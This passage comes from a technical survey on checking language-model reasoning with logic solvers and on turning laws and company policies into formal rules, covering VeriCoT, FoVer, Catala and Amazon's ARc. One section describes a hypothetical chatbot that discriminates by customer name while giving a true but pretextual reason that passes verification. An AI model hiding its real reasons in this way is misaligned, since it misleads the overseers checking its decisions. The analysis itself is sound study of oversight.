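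Nutcracker also did poorly on FraCaS, whose problems require little outside knowledge, so missing knowledge was not its only weakness. In *Higher-order logical inference with compositional semantics*, Mineshima, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues (2015) ran it on 181 of the problems. It got 50% right and ran out of time on 57. Their own system, which used a richer logic that can express "most" directly, got 69% right and never ran out of time. Most of its remaining errors came from the parser.

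Later systems scored higher, but with more help. In *A Type-Theoretical system for the FraCaS test suite*, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis report a system that scored 83% on 174 problems. They gave it ready-made parse trees, so it never had to resolve an ambiguous sentence, and they guided its proofs by hand. They had no separate test problems, and they point out that a lookup table could score 100% under such conditions. Their next version, described in *A Wide-Coverage Symbolic Natural Language Inference System*, scored 89% on 259 problems, again with ready-made parse trees.

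Bos's conclusion applies better to news text than to policies. He found no pair in the competition data where quantifier order mattered. But company rules are full of "every", "any" and "unless", so a policy checker needs both the missing facts and the careful analysis that FraCaS tests.

### Asking a language model for the missing premises

A language model can suggest background knowledge on almost any subject, which WordNet and hand-written rules could not. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, use one to check chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before giving an answer. Their system, VeriCoT, works through a chain one step at a time:

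1. A model translates the step into a formula and adds symbols to the vocabulary if necessary. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. A solver compares the formula with everything established so far. If the formula follows, the step passes. If it conflicts, VeriCoT marks the step as a contradiction.
3. If the formula neither follows nor conflicts, a model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with what is already established.
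4. If the remaining premises make the formula follow, the step passes. Otherwise VeriCoT marks it "ungrounded", meaning unsupported.

A chain passes only if every step passes. VeriCoT also returns the premises in English, each with its source, so that a person can read them.

In Feng and colleagues' worked example, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. One step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. No earlier statement connects age with birth year, so the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, which lets the step follow from Charlie's birth year.

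Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if this step had instead put Charlie's age at 15 or less. But the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which those ages satisfy. The step would be unsupported rather than contradictory, unless another premise set a lower limit.

### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter's generated rules, on questions about US tax law from a collection called SARA, and on biomedical questions from BioASQ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the chains and did the translation. The last column is calculated from the other figures they report:

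| Test | Chains that passed without supplied premises | Chains that passed with them | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94% | 61% |
| Tax law | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87% | 79% |
| Biomedical | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84% | 80% |

Almost no reasoning chains passed verification until a model supplied the unstated premises. Even then, VeriCoT rejected about 85% of the chains on tax questions, although most of them ended in the right answer. More chains would probably pass with a newer model.

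Passing was good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter, but much weaker evidence on the other two tests. Only about 56 tax chains and 86 biomedical chains passed, so the small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. These columns also count right answers without measuring whether the reasoning was sound.

Most failures were unsupported steps. In one ProofWriter chain, the model correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but it also claimed that the only animal that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger. The text says that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT rejected the model's claim, although the conclusion didn't depend on it.

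Supplied premises can also expose errors. One step in a biomedical chain of reasoning was that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). The conclusion was that large drug molecules could pass through these channels. The solver found the contradiction only because a model had added the premise that such drug molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

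A step can also pass without its conclusion being proved. One step in the chain about the mouse concludes that the mouse is big, *since* the tiger visits the mouse and anything that visits the mouse makes it big. The translator wrote this as *if* the tiger visits the mouse and the rule holds, then the mouse is big. That formula is true in every situation, even those where the tiger stays away, so it needs no premises. The same mistake could occur in a shop's checker. If the translator replaced "since" with "if" in "Since a manager approved your refund, and we pay approved refunds, you will get the £800", the promise would pass even if no manager had approved anything.

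### Using the verdicts to improve the reasoning

When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share of chains that passed rose from 45% to 60% on ProofWriter, from 15% to 25% on tax law, and from 25% to 33% on the biomedical questions.

The share of all chains that passed despite a wrong answer also rose, from 2.7% to 6.0% on ProofWriter and from 2.0% to 3.6% on tax law. Of the ProofWriter chains that passed only after revision, about 78% had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed the first time. An operator who lets a chatbot revise rejected reasoning should therefore measure precision after the revisions, because the figure from before them will be too high.

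Revision can also remove useful caution. One chain of reasoning about tax failed because it included a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT could not translate. The model dropped the remark and the chain passed. The remark was unnecessary for that question, but the same procedure would reward a model for dropping a caveat that mattered.

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to choose training examples for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The model scored 51.1% on ProofWriter after training on chains that had passed its checks, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains. On the biomedical questions, it scored 79.7% and 78.5%, respectively.

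### Keeping assumptions separate

In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin have a model translate a whole argument at once. The model puts the text's own claims in one list, definitions in another, and unstated common knowledge in a third, so a reviewer can immediately see which premises it added.

FoVer then checks the lists before it tests the conclusion. It stops with an error if the text's claims contradict one another, or if the common knowledge conflicts with the rest. It also stops if the conclusion appears among the definitions or the common knowledge, since the proof would then assume what it was supposed to prove. This never happened in the experiments. But the check looks only for the conclusion itself, so a model could pass it by adding a premise that leads directly to the conclusion. For example, if the conclusion is "Helen's refund has a manager's approval", the model could add the premise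 "anyone who approves a refund is a manager".

Pei and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the common knowledge. The last two tests use reasoning that language models wrote in answer to questions from StrategyQA and MuSiQue, which take several steps to answer. People had already judged whether the reasoning was logically correct:

| Test | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with |
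|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 95.5% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.4% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| StrategyQA reasoning | 50.8% | 59.2% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| MuSiQue reasoning | 70.0% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% |

Adding common knowledge helped most with StrategyQA, where the reasoning leaves a lot unstated. ProofWriter problems already include everything the solver needs, so adding more could only do harm. That harm was mostly visible as an increase in runs that ended in an error. Accuracy among the runs that finished stayed at about 98%.

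Even with added premises, checking reasoning with the solver was not always more accurate than asking a model directly whether it was correct. When Pei and colleagues asked the same two models directly about the StrategyQA reasoning, the models were right 79.2% and 75.8% of the time, well above FoVer's results. On MuSiQue, FoVer was more accurate.

### Letting the logic consult the model

VeriCoT and FoVer both have a model write premises, and then treat them as true. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2025 proposal in which the reasoning program instead queries the model whenever it needs the truth value of an individual statement, such as *Manager(helen)*.

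It asks two separate questions, whether the model can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. This gives four main results:

| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | The model contradicts itself |
| No | No | The model doesn't know |

In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer.

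Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which contradictory premises don't entail every conclusion, so a contradiction about one drug doesn't affect conclusions about another. They tried it on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which the program inferred 712 more. The program found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as an inference that opioids are not addictive.

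Asking both questions also helped on its own, raising a combined measure of precision and recall by about 6 percentage points over asking one, on factual questions from two benchmarks. However, coverage fell because the method abstains when the model gives contradictory answers or lacks the information to answer.

Allen and colleagues prove that their method keeps the logic sound and complete. The conclusions can still be false if the model gives a false answer, such as confirming that Helen is a manager when she is not.

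### Who reads the premises

A model that supplies premises is strongly biased toward confirming the answer it is checking. VeriCoT asks the model for premises that would make a particular step follow. If the step is wrong, only a false premise, or one the source doesn't support, can make it follow. For example, when the shop's chatbot writes that a refund Helen approved has a manager's approval, the proof needs *Manager(helen)*, and the model can write that premise just as easily if Helen is a cashier.

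The solver removes only premises that conflict with what it already has, and nothing in the shop's rules conflicts with Helen being a manager. Feng and colleagues therefore had language models judge the premises too. On tax law, the judges found that the text supported 93.5% of the premises attributed to it and that 83.9% of the common-sense premises were acceptable. If a chain relied on three common-sense premises and errors were independent, all three would be acceptable only about 59% of the time.

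Those judges can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the premises, and *VERICOT* reports no comparison with human judgments. Showing their assessments to the model during revision made little difference. On ProofWriter, the share of chains that passed rose from 60.1% to 60.6%, and precision was about the same.

A person could review the premises instead, but this takes time. The five-step chain about the mouse had eight premises, of which five restated the text and three were that the mouse, the tiger and the rabbit were different animals. The judges considered about a fifth of common-sense premises unnecessary, so a reviewer would also spend time on those. Someone who approves hundreds of obvious statements a day may not notice the premise that Helen is a manager.

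The shop can avoid much of this work by looking up facts in its own records. A staff list can settle whether Helen is a manager, and the checker could abstain if the list doesn't mention her. For general knowledge, the shop could approve a fixed set of premises in advance and use them in every check. Each premise then needs only one careful reading, but the checker will give no verdict on any claim that depends on a premise outside the set.

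### A valid argument may not be the real reason

If every premise is true and every step follows, the written reasoning is a good argument for the answer. The model may still have reached the answer some other way and written the argument afterwards.

After revision with VeriCoT, the share of ProofWriter chains that passed rose by 15 percentage points, but the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. In the chain about the mouse, the model gave the same answer before and after revision, and only its argument changed. A model can therefore produce a passing argument for an answer it has already given.

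This matters when an overseer wants to check the reason for a decision. Suppose the shop's chatbot tends to refuse refunds to customers with foreign names. It refuses one of them, saying that the policy requires a receipt and that she doesn't have one. Both statements are true and the refusal follows from them, so the check passes. But if the chatbot gives refunds to other customers who have no receipt, the missing receipt was not the real reason.

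To discover this, the shop would have to run the same request again with a different name, or with a receipt attached, and see whether the answer changed, because examining that one explanation would not reveal it.

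## Writing specifications in logic

The checks described so far require the shop's rules to be in logic already. Somebody has to write those rules, and a mistake in one affects every verdict that depends on it. Law has the longest record of translating rules into logic, because statutes are written in prose and officials must apply them to huge numbers of cases.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

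In the summer of 1983, the student Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation, which was written in an extended form of Prolog. A demonstration program with about 150 of the rules prompted the user for facts such as a person's date and place of birth, determined whether that person was a citizen, and listed the rules it had used.

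Under the Act's first rule, someone born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, their mother or father was a citizen or had settled there. A later section says that a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and another lets children become legitimate when their parents marry. Whether a man counts as a father therefore depends on the date, so every rule that mentioned parents had to be changed.

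The Act also contains a default. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious translation, that the baby is a citizen if the program can't show that the parents failed to qualify, fails when nobody knows who the parents are. Prolog can't prove that they qualified, so it treats the claim that they did as false and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what the section is meant to do. Sergot and colleagues had to write a special rule that counts the contrary as shown only when both parents are known.

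The exercise also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are later found and neither qualified, the child no longer has a basis for citizenship, and the Act has no provision for this.

Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity than they expected. They also point out that a program can rigorously derive theorems from axioms, but there is no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms, so people can only test them on cases and correct them.

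### A rule and its exception

Suppose the shop's policy promises a refund to anyone who returns an item within 30 days, and three pages later it excludes gift cards. As plain implications, the two rules are:

*if InTime, then Refund*

*if GiftCard, then not Refund*

When a customer returns a gift card after ten days, the first rule requires a refund and the second forbids it. The rules and facts contradict each other, so the checker can't return a useful verdict.

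One repair is to write the exception into the rule:

*if InTime and not GiftCard, then Refund*

This removes the contradiction, but someone has to edit the first rule whenever the shop adds an exception. The solver also needs a premise that a customer's item isn't a gift card before it can prove that she gets a refund. With ten exceptions, the premises would have to rule out all ten.

The other repair keeps the rules separate and ranks them. An exception to the exception then needs only one more line:

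1. *InTime ⇒ Refund*
2. *GiftCard ⇒ not Refund* (beats rule 1)
3. *GiftCard and Faulty ⇒ Refund* (beats rule 2)

The double arrow means "normally". The program can prove a conclusion only if a rule for it has conditions that hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either not apply or be overridden by a rule that does apply.

| Known facts | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
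| Returned in time | 1 | Refund |
| Returned in time, gift card | 1 and 2 | No refund |
| Returned in time, gift card, faulty | 1, 2 and 3 | Refund |

In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion, but under the ranked rules, learning that the item is a gift card removes the conclusion that it can be refunded. People read policies this way, but it makes omissions more dangerous. If the translator overlooks "gift card" in the customer's message, the ranked rules approve the refund, while the edited implication would leave it unproved.

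*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic of this kind that also has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. In one example, an incomplete formalization of a telecoms rule lists four situations in which a company may close a customer's complaint, but leaves out the general rule that the company must otherwise keep it open. Each of the four lines is reasonable, but together they do not prohibit the company from closing any complaint.

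### Catala and the tax code

Catala (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) is a programming language built around ranked defaults. Programmers write the code for each paragraph of a law next to that paragraph, in the order the law uses. If two definitions of the same value apply and neither has priority, Catala reports a conflict and points to both.

Merigoux and colleagues' main example is section 121 of the US tax code. Its first paragraph lets people leave the profit from selling their home out of their income if they owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps the amount at $250,000. Another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one cancels the whole exemption if the seller used the exemption for another sale in the past two years. Someone who formalized only the first paragraph would get many cases wrong. The team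 formalized about 15% of the section in four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers.

They also formalized the 27 articles of the social security code that define French family benefits. They compared their program with OpenFisca, the software behind an official benefits calculator, and found that OpenFisca lacked an exception to the income cap, which doesn't apply to families with one child in overseas territories.

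Review by lawyers is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Merigoux and colleagues reversed one comparison in the section 121 code, so that "at most" became "at least", and showed the code to 18 French law students who had never programmed. Seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of them had missed the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this result encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students didn't know US tax law.

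### Transitional rules and open terms

A formalization can also go wrong because a relevant rule isn't in the law's main text. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise and compared its results with what companies had disclosed in 10,901 annual reports. When the size limits changed in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that already qualified keep their status until March 2018. Adding this provision and a related rule to the program raised its agreement with the companies' disclosures in the 2015 to 2017 reports from 83–86% to 89–90%.

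The same provision has two defensible readings, which differ on whether these companies then get another three years. The disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results. This is evidence of how companies apply the law, but they could be applying it wrongly.

Some legal terms have no precise definition, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" in the Nationality Act. Drafters often leave such terms open on purpose so that officials can judge cases nobody foresaw. Sergot and colleagues handled them simply, with conditional answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a language called s(LAW) that instead gives several answers, depending on how someone resolves the open terms.

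Replacing an open term with a fixed threshold would also prevent its meaning from changing. German insurers can dispute a hospital's entitlement to perform certain procedures if they have "justified substantial doubts" about whether it will do enough of them. Over the four years of decisions in Bae's data, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%. Bae concludes that this judgment can't be encoded.

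### Language models as drafters of rules

Formalizing law by hand is slow, which makes language models attractive for the job. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. The experiment with Texas traffic and wildlife rules tested whether formulas kept the meaning of the original text. Two studies from 2026 examine the decisions such formulas produce.

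Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 recreate 95 decision programs that the Dutch government uses to tell people whether they need an environmental permit. For 58 of them, he could run both versions on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. Even when the prompt listed the exact inputs and outputs, the versions agreed on only 51–53% of cases on average. The results varied a lot between attempts. With the best of five attempts for each program, a third matched the government's version completely and half matched it on at least 90% of cases.

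These figures may understate what models can do, because Graus turned off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning and gave unlikely combinations of inputs the same weight as common ones. The results also show that a program's resemblance to the official one is a poor guide to its accuracy. One program about wind turbine noise had a structure very similar to the official program's but agreed with it on only 30% of cases. Another, about alarm systems, had two decision steps where the official one had nine, yet agreed with it on every case.

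Cross-references were a problem for one type of program, which decides what kind of permit or notice an activity needs. The average structural similarity of these programs to the official versions fell from 0.60 for laws with up to four cross-references to 0.37 for laws with nine or more.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models formalize ten provisions of EU law. They needed no official version because they compared the models' versions with each other, using a solver to find cases where two versions gave different results. Of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare, about half gave different results on at least one case. A language model turned some of these cases into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

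In one story, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' formalizations of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system and four allowed it, because the models had read an exception about law enforcement differently. Published commentary on the Act is divided over the same words. In another case, the formalizations disagreed because one model had made a mistake about unfair contract terms. The method finds both kinds of disagreement, but it misses errors that models share. For example, two of the models misread a definition in the rule on contract terms in the same way.

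Bae cites a 2021 experiment in which legally trained people also produced different formalizations of the Australian Copyright Act unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Some of the disagreement between models therefore probably comes from the law itself. This also makes scores hard to interpret, because a model can score well by sharing the grader's reading of the law. Bae had four models write rules for the Korean case. Supplying the right provisions seemed to help more when he graded the results against his own reading than when he graded them against the companies' records.

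There is less evidence on contracts. Laxman, Mayer and Ramakrishnan's *Integrating Formal Verification into LLM Pipelines for Regulatory Compliance and Analysis Workflows* describes a planned system that would use a solver to check US defense contracts against procurement rules, but it reports no results.

Unlike people who formalize legislation, a company that formalizes its own policy can ask the people who wrote it what they meant, or change the policy. This is why Amazon's customers review the rules that a model drafts from their documents.

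### "Do no harm" and Guaranteed Safe AI

Unlike the shop's rules, which mention amounts and approvals found in its records, "Do no harm" mentions nothing that a program could look up. To formalize it, someone has to decide what counts as harm, who can suffer it, what period to consider, and how much risk to accept, since a rule against any risk of harm would forbid most medical treatment.

Some researchers nevertheless want formal guarantees about what AI systems do in the world, beyond what they write. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this position in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

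- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to switching and to changes in demand. The specification might require that the chance of a blackout on any day stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that a control plan meets this requirement before the system could use it.

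Critics object that properties such as "harmless" are hard to state formally. Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to capture all of human values. A system with a narrow job can have a narrow specification, such as limits on voltage, and cautious authors can forbid more than is necessary. This is a good answer for a power grid, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose chatbot, which might give someone bad advice about a divorce without breaking any limit that an engineer could write down.

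Another objection is that the world model will be wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require models and measurements that nobody has for something as complex as the human body. Supporters reply that the world model can include uncertainty, so that the proof must hold for a range of possible worlds. Monitors can also compare its predictions with events and switch to a safe fallback when the two diverge. But the true situation may lie outside the range, and monitoring works only if the divergence shows up before the damage is done and a safe fallback exists. Stopping a power grid controller abruptly, for example, could cause a blackout.

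The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, built its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme on this idea. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The plan was to develop the mathematical tools and test them in areas such as energy, where engineers already have detailed models.

### Leaving the vague parts to a model

A less ambitious approach is to formalize only the structure of a policy and have a language model judge the conditions. In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) have a model break a policy into yes-or-no questions and join them with "and", "or" and "not". Another model answers each question "yes", "no" or "maybe" from what the user has said.

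If the shop requires both a receipt and a manager's approval, and the customer has mentioned only the receipt, "yes and maybe" gives "maybe", so the system asks about the approval. If she has no receipt, "no and maybe" gives "no", so the system doesn't need to ask.

The models had more trouble choosing the questions than writing the formulas. On 193 policies with hand-made formulas, Llama 3 70B wrote a formula equivalent to the hand-made one about 92% of the time when the prompt supplied the questions. When the models also had to find the questions, the best did so only 40–45% of the time.

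Erwin and colleagues also had the model write three formulas for each conversation. All three were equivalent in 97.5% of the cases where the system's final answer was right, but also in 87.4% of those where it was wrong, so agreement was a weak sign of accuracy. Some of the answers marked wrong were defensible. For a tax exemption on goods sold to charities, the system asked whether the buyer was a charity, as a checker should, while the reference answer often assumed it was.

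*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Stern et al., 2026) describes a language called Logitext, which keeps vague wording inside the formula. For example, a website's policy might tell moderators to delete any hateful post that also poses an immediate threat. Logitext represents "hateful" and "poses an immediate threat" with separate symbols, each attached to the original words. A language model decides whether each phrase is true of the post, and a solver combines the results.

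Logitext can also work in reverse. The solver chooses a combination of true and false conditions, a model writes a post to fit it, and another call to the model checks each condition. A company could use this to generate test cases for a policy. GPT-5 on its own missed more than 99% of the valid combinations the solver could list.

For judging existing text, the results were mixed. On five legal tasks with 100 examples each, the share of correct answers was:

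| Task | Model with examples | Logitext |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a warranty in a contract | 50% | 61% |
| Whether a US federal court can hear a dispute | 76% | 83% |
| Whether a question is about housing law | 50% | 60% |
| Supply-chain disclosure: verification | 58% | 59% |
| Supply-chain disclosure: certification | 72% | 33% |

Oh and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to wrong judgments about single conditions. The model had sometimes avoided these errors when it considered the text as a whole. Some annotations also treated a list of examples as a list of requirements. If the shop asked for "proof of purchase, such as a receipt and a bank statement", customers would then have to bring both.

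A wrong judgment about one condition doesn't always change the verdict. If a policy covers messages that target people by race, gender *or* nationality, a mistake about gender makes no difference when the message clearly targets a nationality. In a small test, GPT-4.1 nano misjudged at least one condition for most messages. It usually made the same mistake every time it saw the same message, and it misjudged some conditions for nearly every message. This suggests that a company could use a set of test messages to find such conditions and then reword them.

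## Checking answers against a company policy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, combine most of the steps described so far. Language models draft a company's rules in logic, and people can review the draft. Several models then translate each chatbot answer into logic, and a solver compares it with the rules. In November 2025, An and colleagues published tests of the whole system, so their results include errors from every step.

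### From a document to a policy model

ARc first splits the policy document into passages. In each passage, a language model identifies statements it can formalize and writes variables and rules for them in SMT-LIB, the solver language shown earlier in the refund example. If the code is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. It also writes an English description of each variable, which later guides the translation of answers.

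Two passages may use different names for the same thing, such as *RefundAmount* and *AmountRefunded*. ARc converts each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges variables whose embeddings are similar. It renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning. A mistake at this stage could affect many rules. If ARc merged the price of an item with the sum refunded, the shop's £500 rule would apply to a £20 partial refund on an £800 camera. If it kept two names for the same sum, the solver couldn't connect the rules that use one name with the rules that use the other.

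A program then checks the rules for contradictions and unused variables. The company's reviewers can read the rules as code or as English sentences generated from fixed templates, and they can describe corrections in ordinary English for a model to make. The product also produces what AWS calls a fidelity report, which scores how well the rules cover the document and links each rule to the statements it came from.

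AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of test. In the first, the solver generates a scenario, such as an £800 refund with no approval, and the reviewer decides whether the policy allows it. This test involves no translation by a model, so a wrong result means that a rule is wrong. In the second, the reviewer writes a question, an answer and the expected verdict. A failure could come from either the rules or the translation.

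### From an answer to a finding

In the experiments, three language models separately translated each question and answer. Each translation consists of one or more pairs of a premise and a conclusion, such as the premise *Amount = 800 and not Approved* and the conclusion *Paid*. ARc gives each pair a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that imply "if the premise is true, so is the conclusion".

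The one exception is that ARc doesn't count a translation as support if it contradicts the premise. For example, if a translator misreads £800 as £80, its translation implies that the amount is not 800. It therefore implies every statement that begins "if the amount is 800", because such a statement is true whenever the amount is not 800.

Each claim receives one of seven findings. The examples assume that the shop has only its original rule, that refunds above £500 need a manager's approval:

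| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises. | "We can't pay this as things stand," about £800 with no approval |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them. | "You will get the £800," with no approval |
| Satisfiable | The claim is consistent with them but doesn't follow. | "You will get the £800," when nobody has mentioned approval |
| Impossible | The premises alone contradict the rules. | A customer says the shop has already paid her £800 without approval. |
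| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations support the claim. | "They can approve it," when "they" could be anyone |
| NoTranslations | The policy's vocabulary can't express the text. | "We value your custom." |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long. | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |

By default, all three translations must support a claim before ARc gives one of the first four findings. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests adding units and formats to the variable descriptions if the translators often disagree. If the text itself is vague, the application should ask the user what they meant.

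An answer can get several findings. If the chatbot writes "You'll get the £800 and a free bag" and all three translators include the £800 but only one includes the bag, the bag appears as a separate claim with a confidence of one third. An operator who looks only for a "Valid" finding could overlook the bag.

ARc's rules also can't contain "every" or "some". An and colleagues argue that policies written for people seldom need complicated uses of these words. The shop needs only a single yes-or-no variable for approval, as in the earlier examples. But its policy has only one *Amount*, so if a customer asks about two refunds, the translators have to put each refund in a separate claim.

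### The park example in full

The first section mentioned a senior with $35.40 who wanted to visit a park in low season, and a chatbot that wrongly told her she couldn't afford it. Credits cost 60 cents each, count for a dollar and come in groups of five. They can cover at most half of the fee, which limits her to 15. The calculation is:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
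| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | None | $9 |
| Rest of the fee in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| 10% tax | $3.25 | $3.2125 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

ARc translated the answer as the claim that the park would not admit her. It returned "Satisfiable", with one scenario for each column of the table. She can get in if she buys credits and can't if she doesn't.

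This result depends on how one reads the policy's statement that tax applies to "the final expense". In the table, tax applies to what she spends. If the park taxed the full fee of $38.125, the tax would be $3.81 and she would need $35.94, so the chatbot's answer would be right. The solver can't choose between these readings, so somebody at the park would have to. The two published scenarios also use the variable for the final fee inconsistently, since it is $38.125 before tax in one and $35.75 including tax in the other. Careful reviewers should catch this kind of problem.

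### The main experiment

ConditionalQA contains questions about long documents, with answers that are often correct only under stated conditions. An and colleagues took 349 correct answers from it and altered others to make them incorrect, removing a necessary condition from 52, reversing the answer in 103, and combining contradictory answers in four. They also included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. ARc generated the formal policies without human review.

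The 522 items produced 1,566 decisions for each method, which suggests that each method judged every item three times. For comparison, An and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a judge, both alone and in groups of three, and several published methods. One of these, SelfCheckGPT, tests whether an answer is consistent with other answers from the same model. "Soundness" here is 100% minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals:

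| Method | Right approvals, of 1,047 | Wrong approvals, of 519 | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three of three translations agree | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 213 | 21 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 20.3% |
| ARc, one translation | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
| Three judges, all approve | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| Three judges, two approve | 525 | 58 | 96.3% | 90.1% | 50.1% |
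| One judge with extended reasoning | 598 | 80 | 94.9% | 88.2% | 57.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 746 | 78 | 95.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |
| Logic-LM | 212 | 40 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 20.2% |

At its strictest setting, ARc was the only method above 99% soundness. It approved 176 answers, of which 13 (about one in 14) were wrong. Its soundness is much higher than its precision because it approved so few answers. Approving 176 answers at random would have scored about 96.3% soundness, the same as two of the three judges, although a third of the approved answers would have been wrong.

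Requiring the translations to agree didn't make approvals more reliable. Compared with a single translation, it removed nine of the 22 wrong approvals but also 169 of the 332 right ones. Precision fell from 93.8% to 92.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The translators may have shared many of their mistakes, and errors in the policy affect every translation.

The results with a single translation are better evidence for using a solver, because ARc then made more correct approvals and fewer wrong ones than the three unanimous judges.

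The rules also helped without the solver. An and colleagues gave the three judges ARc's formal rules instead of the original document. When all three had to approve, they approved 259 answers correctly and 18 wrongly, for a soundness of 98.9% and a recall of 24.7%. Both figures were higher than ARc's when two of its three translations had to agree. Some of ARc's advantage may therefore come from writing the policy as explicit rules. When the judges had both the rules and the document, they approved 358 answers correctly but 37 wrongly.

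These comparisons rest on few errors. If each item did appear three times, the 13 wrong approvals could come from as few as five different answers. The incorrect answers were also mostly mechanical changes to correct ones, and a real chatbot may make subtler mistakes.

A real chatbot would probably also be correct more often than the two-thirds of the time seen here, which would raise precision. If 90% of its answers were correct and ARc's pass rates stayed the same, about 98% of the answers ARc approved would be correct.

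Disagreement between translations can also help to correct them. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models translate requirements into temporal logic, finds cases where the formulas differ, and uses those cases to guide the models towards a single formula. On two carefully filtered test sets, it was right 96.4% and 100% of the time. A checker that did this would abstain less often than ARc. But agreement reached this way is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, as it was when FOL-Proof showed a model the grammar's formulas.

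### Reviewing an airline's refund policy

The policies in the main experiment were small. For a more realistic test, An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with several person-hours of human review. They tested both versions on statements from the policy, questions and answers from a language model, and questions and answers from three people:

| | Right approvals, of 44 | Wrong approvals, of 18 | Precision | Recall |
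|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 11 | 2 | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| With review | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Part of the review was deciding what the policy meant. The policy allows passengers a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but does not specify whether this applies to someone who took the delayed flight. It was also unclear what should happen if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it.

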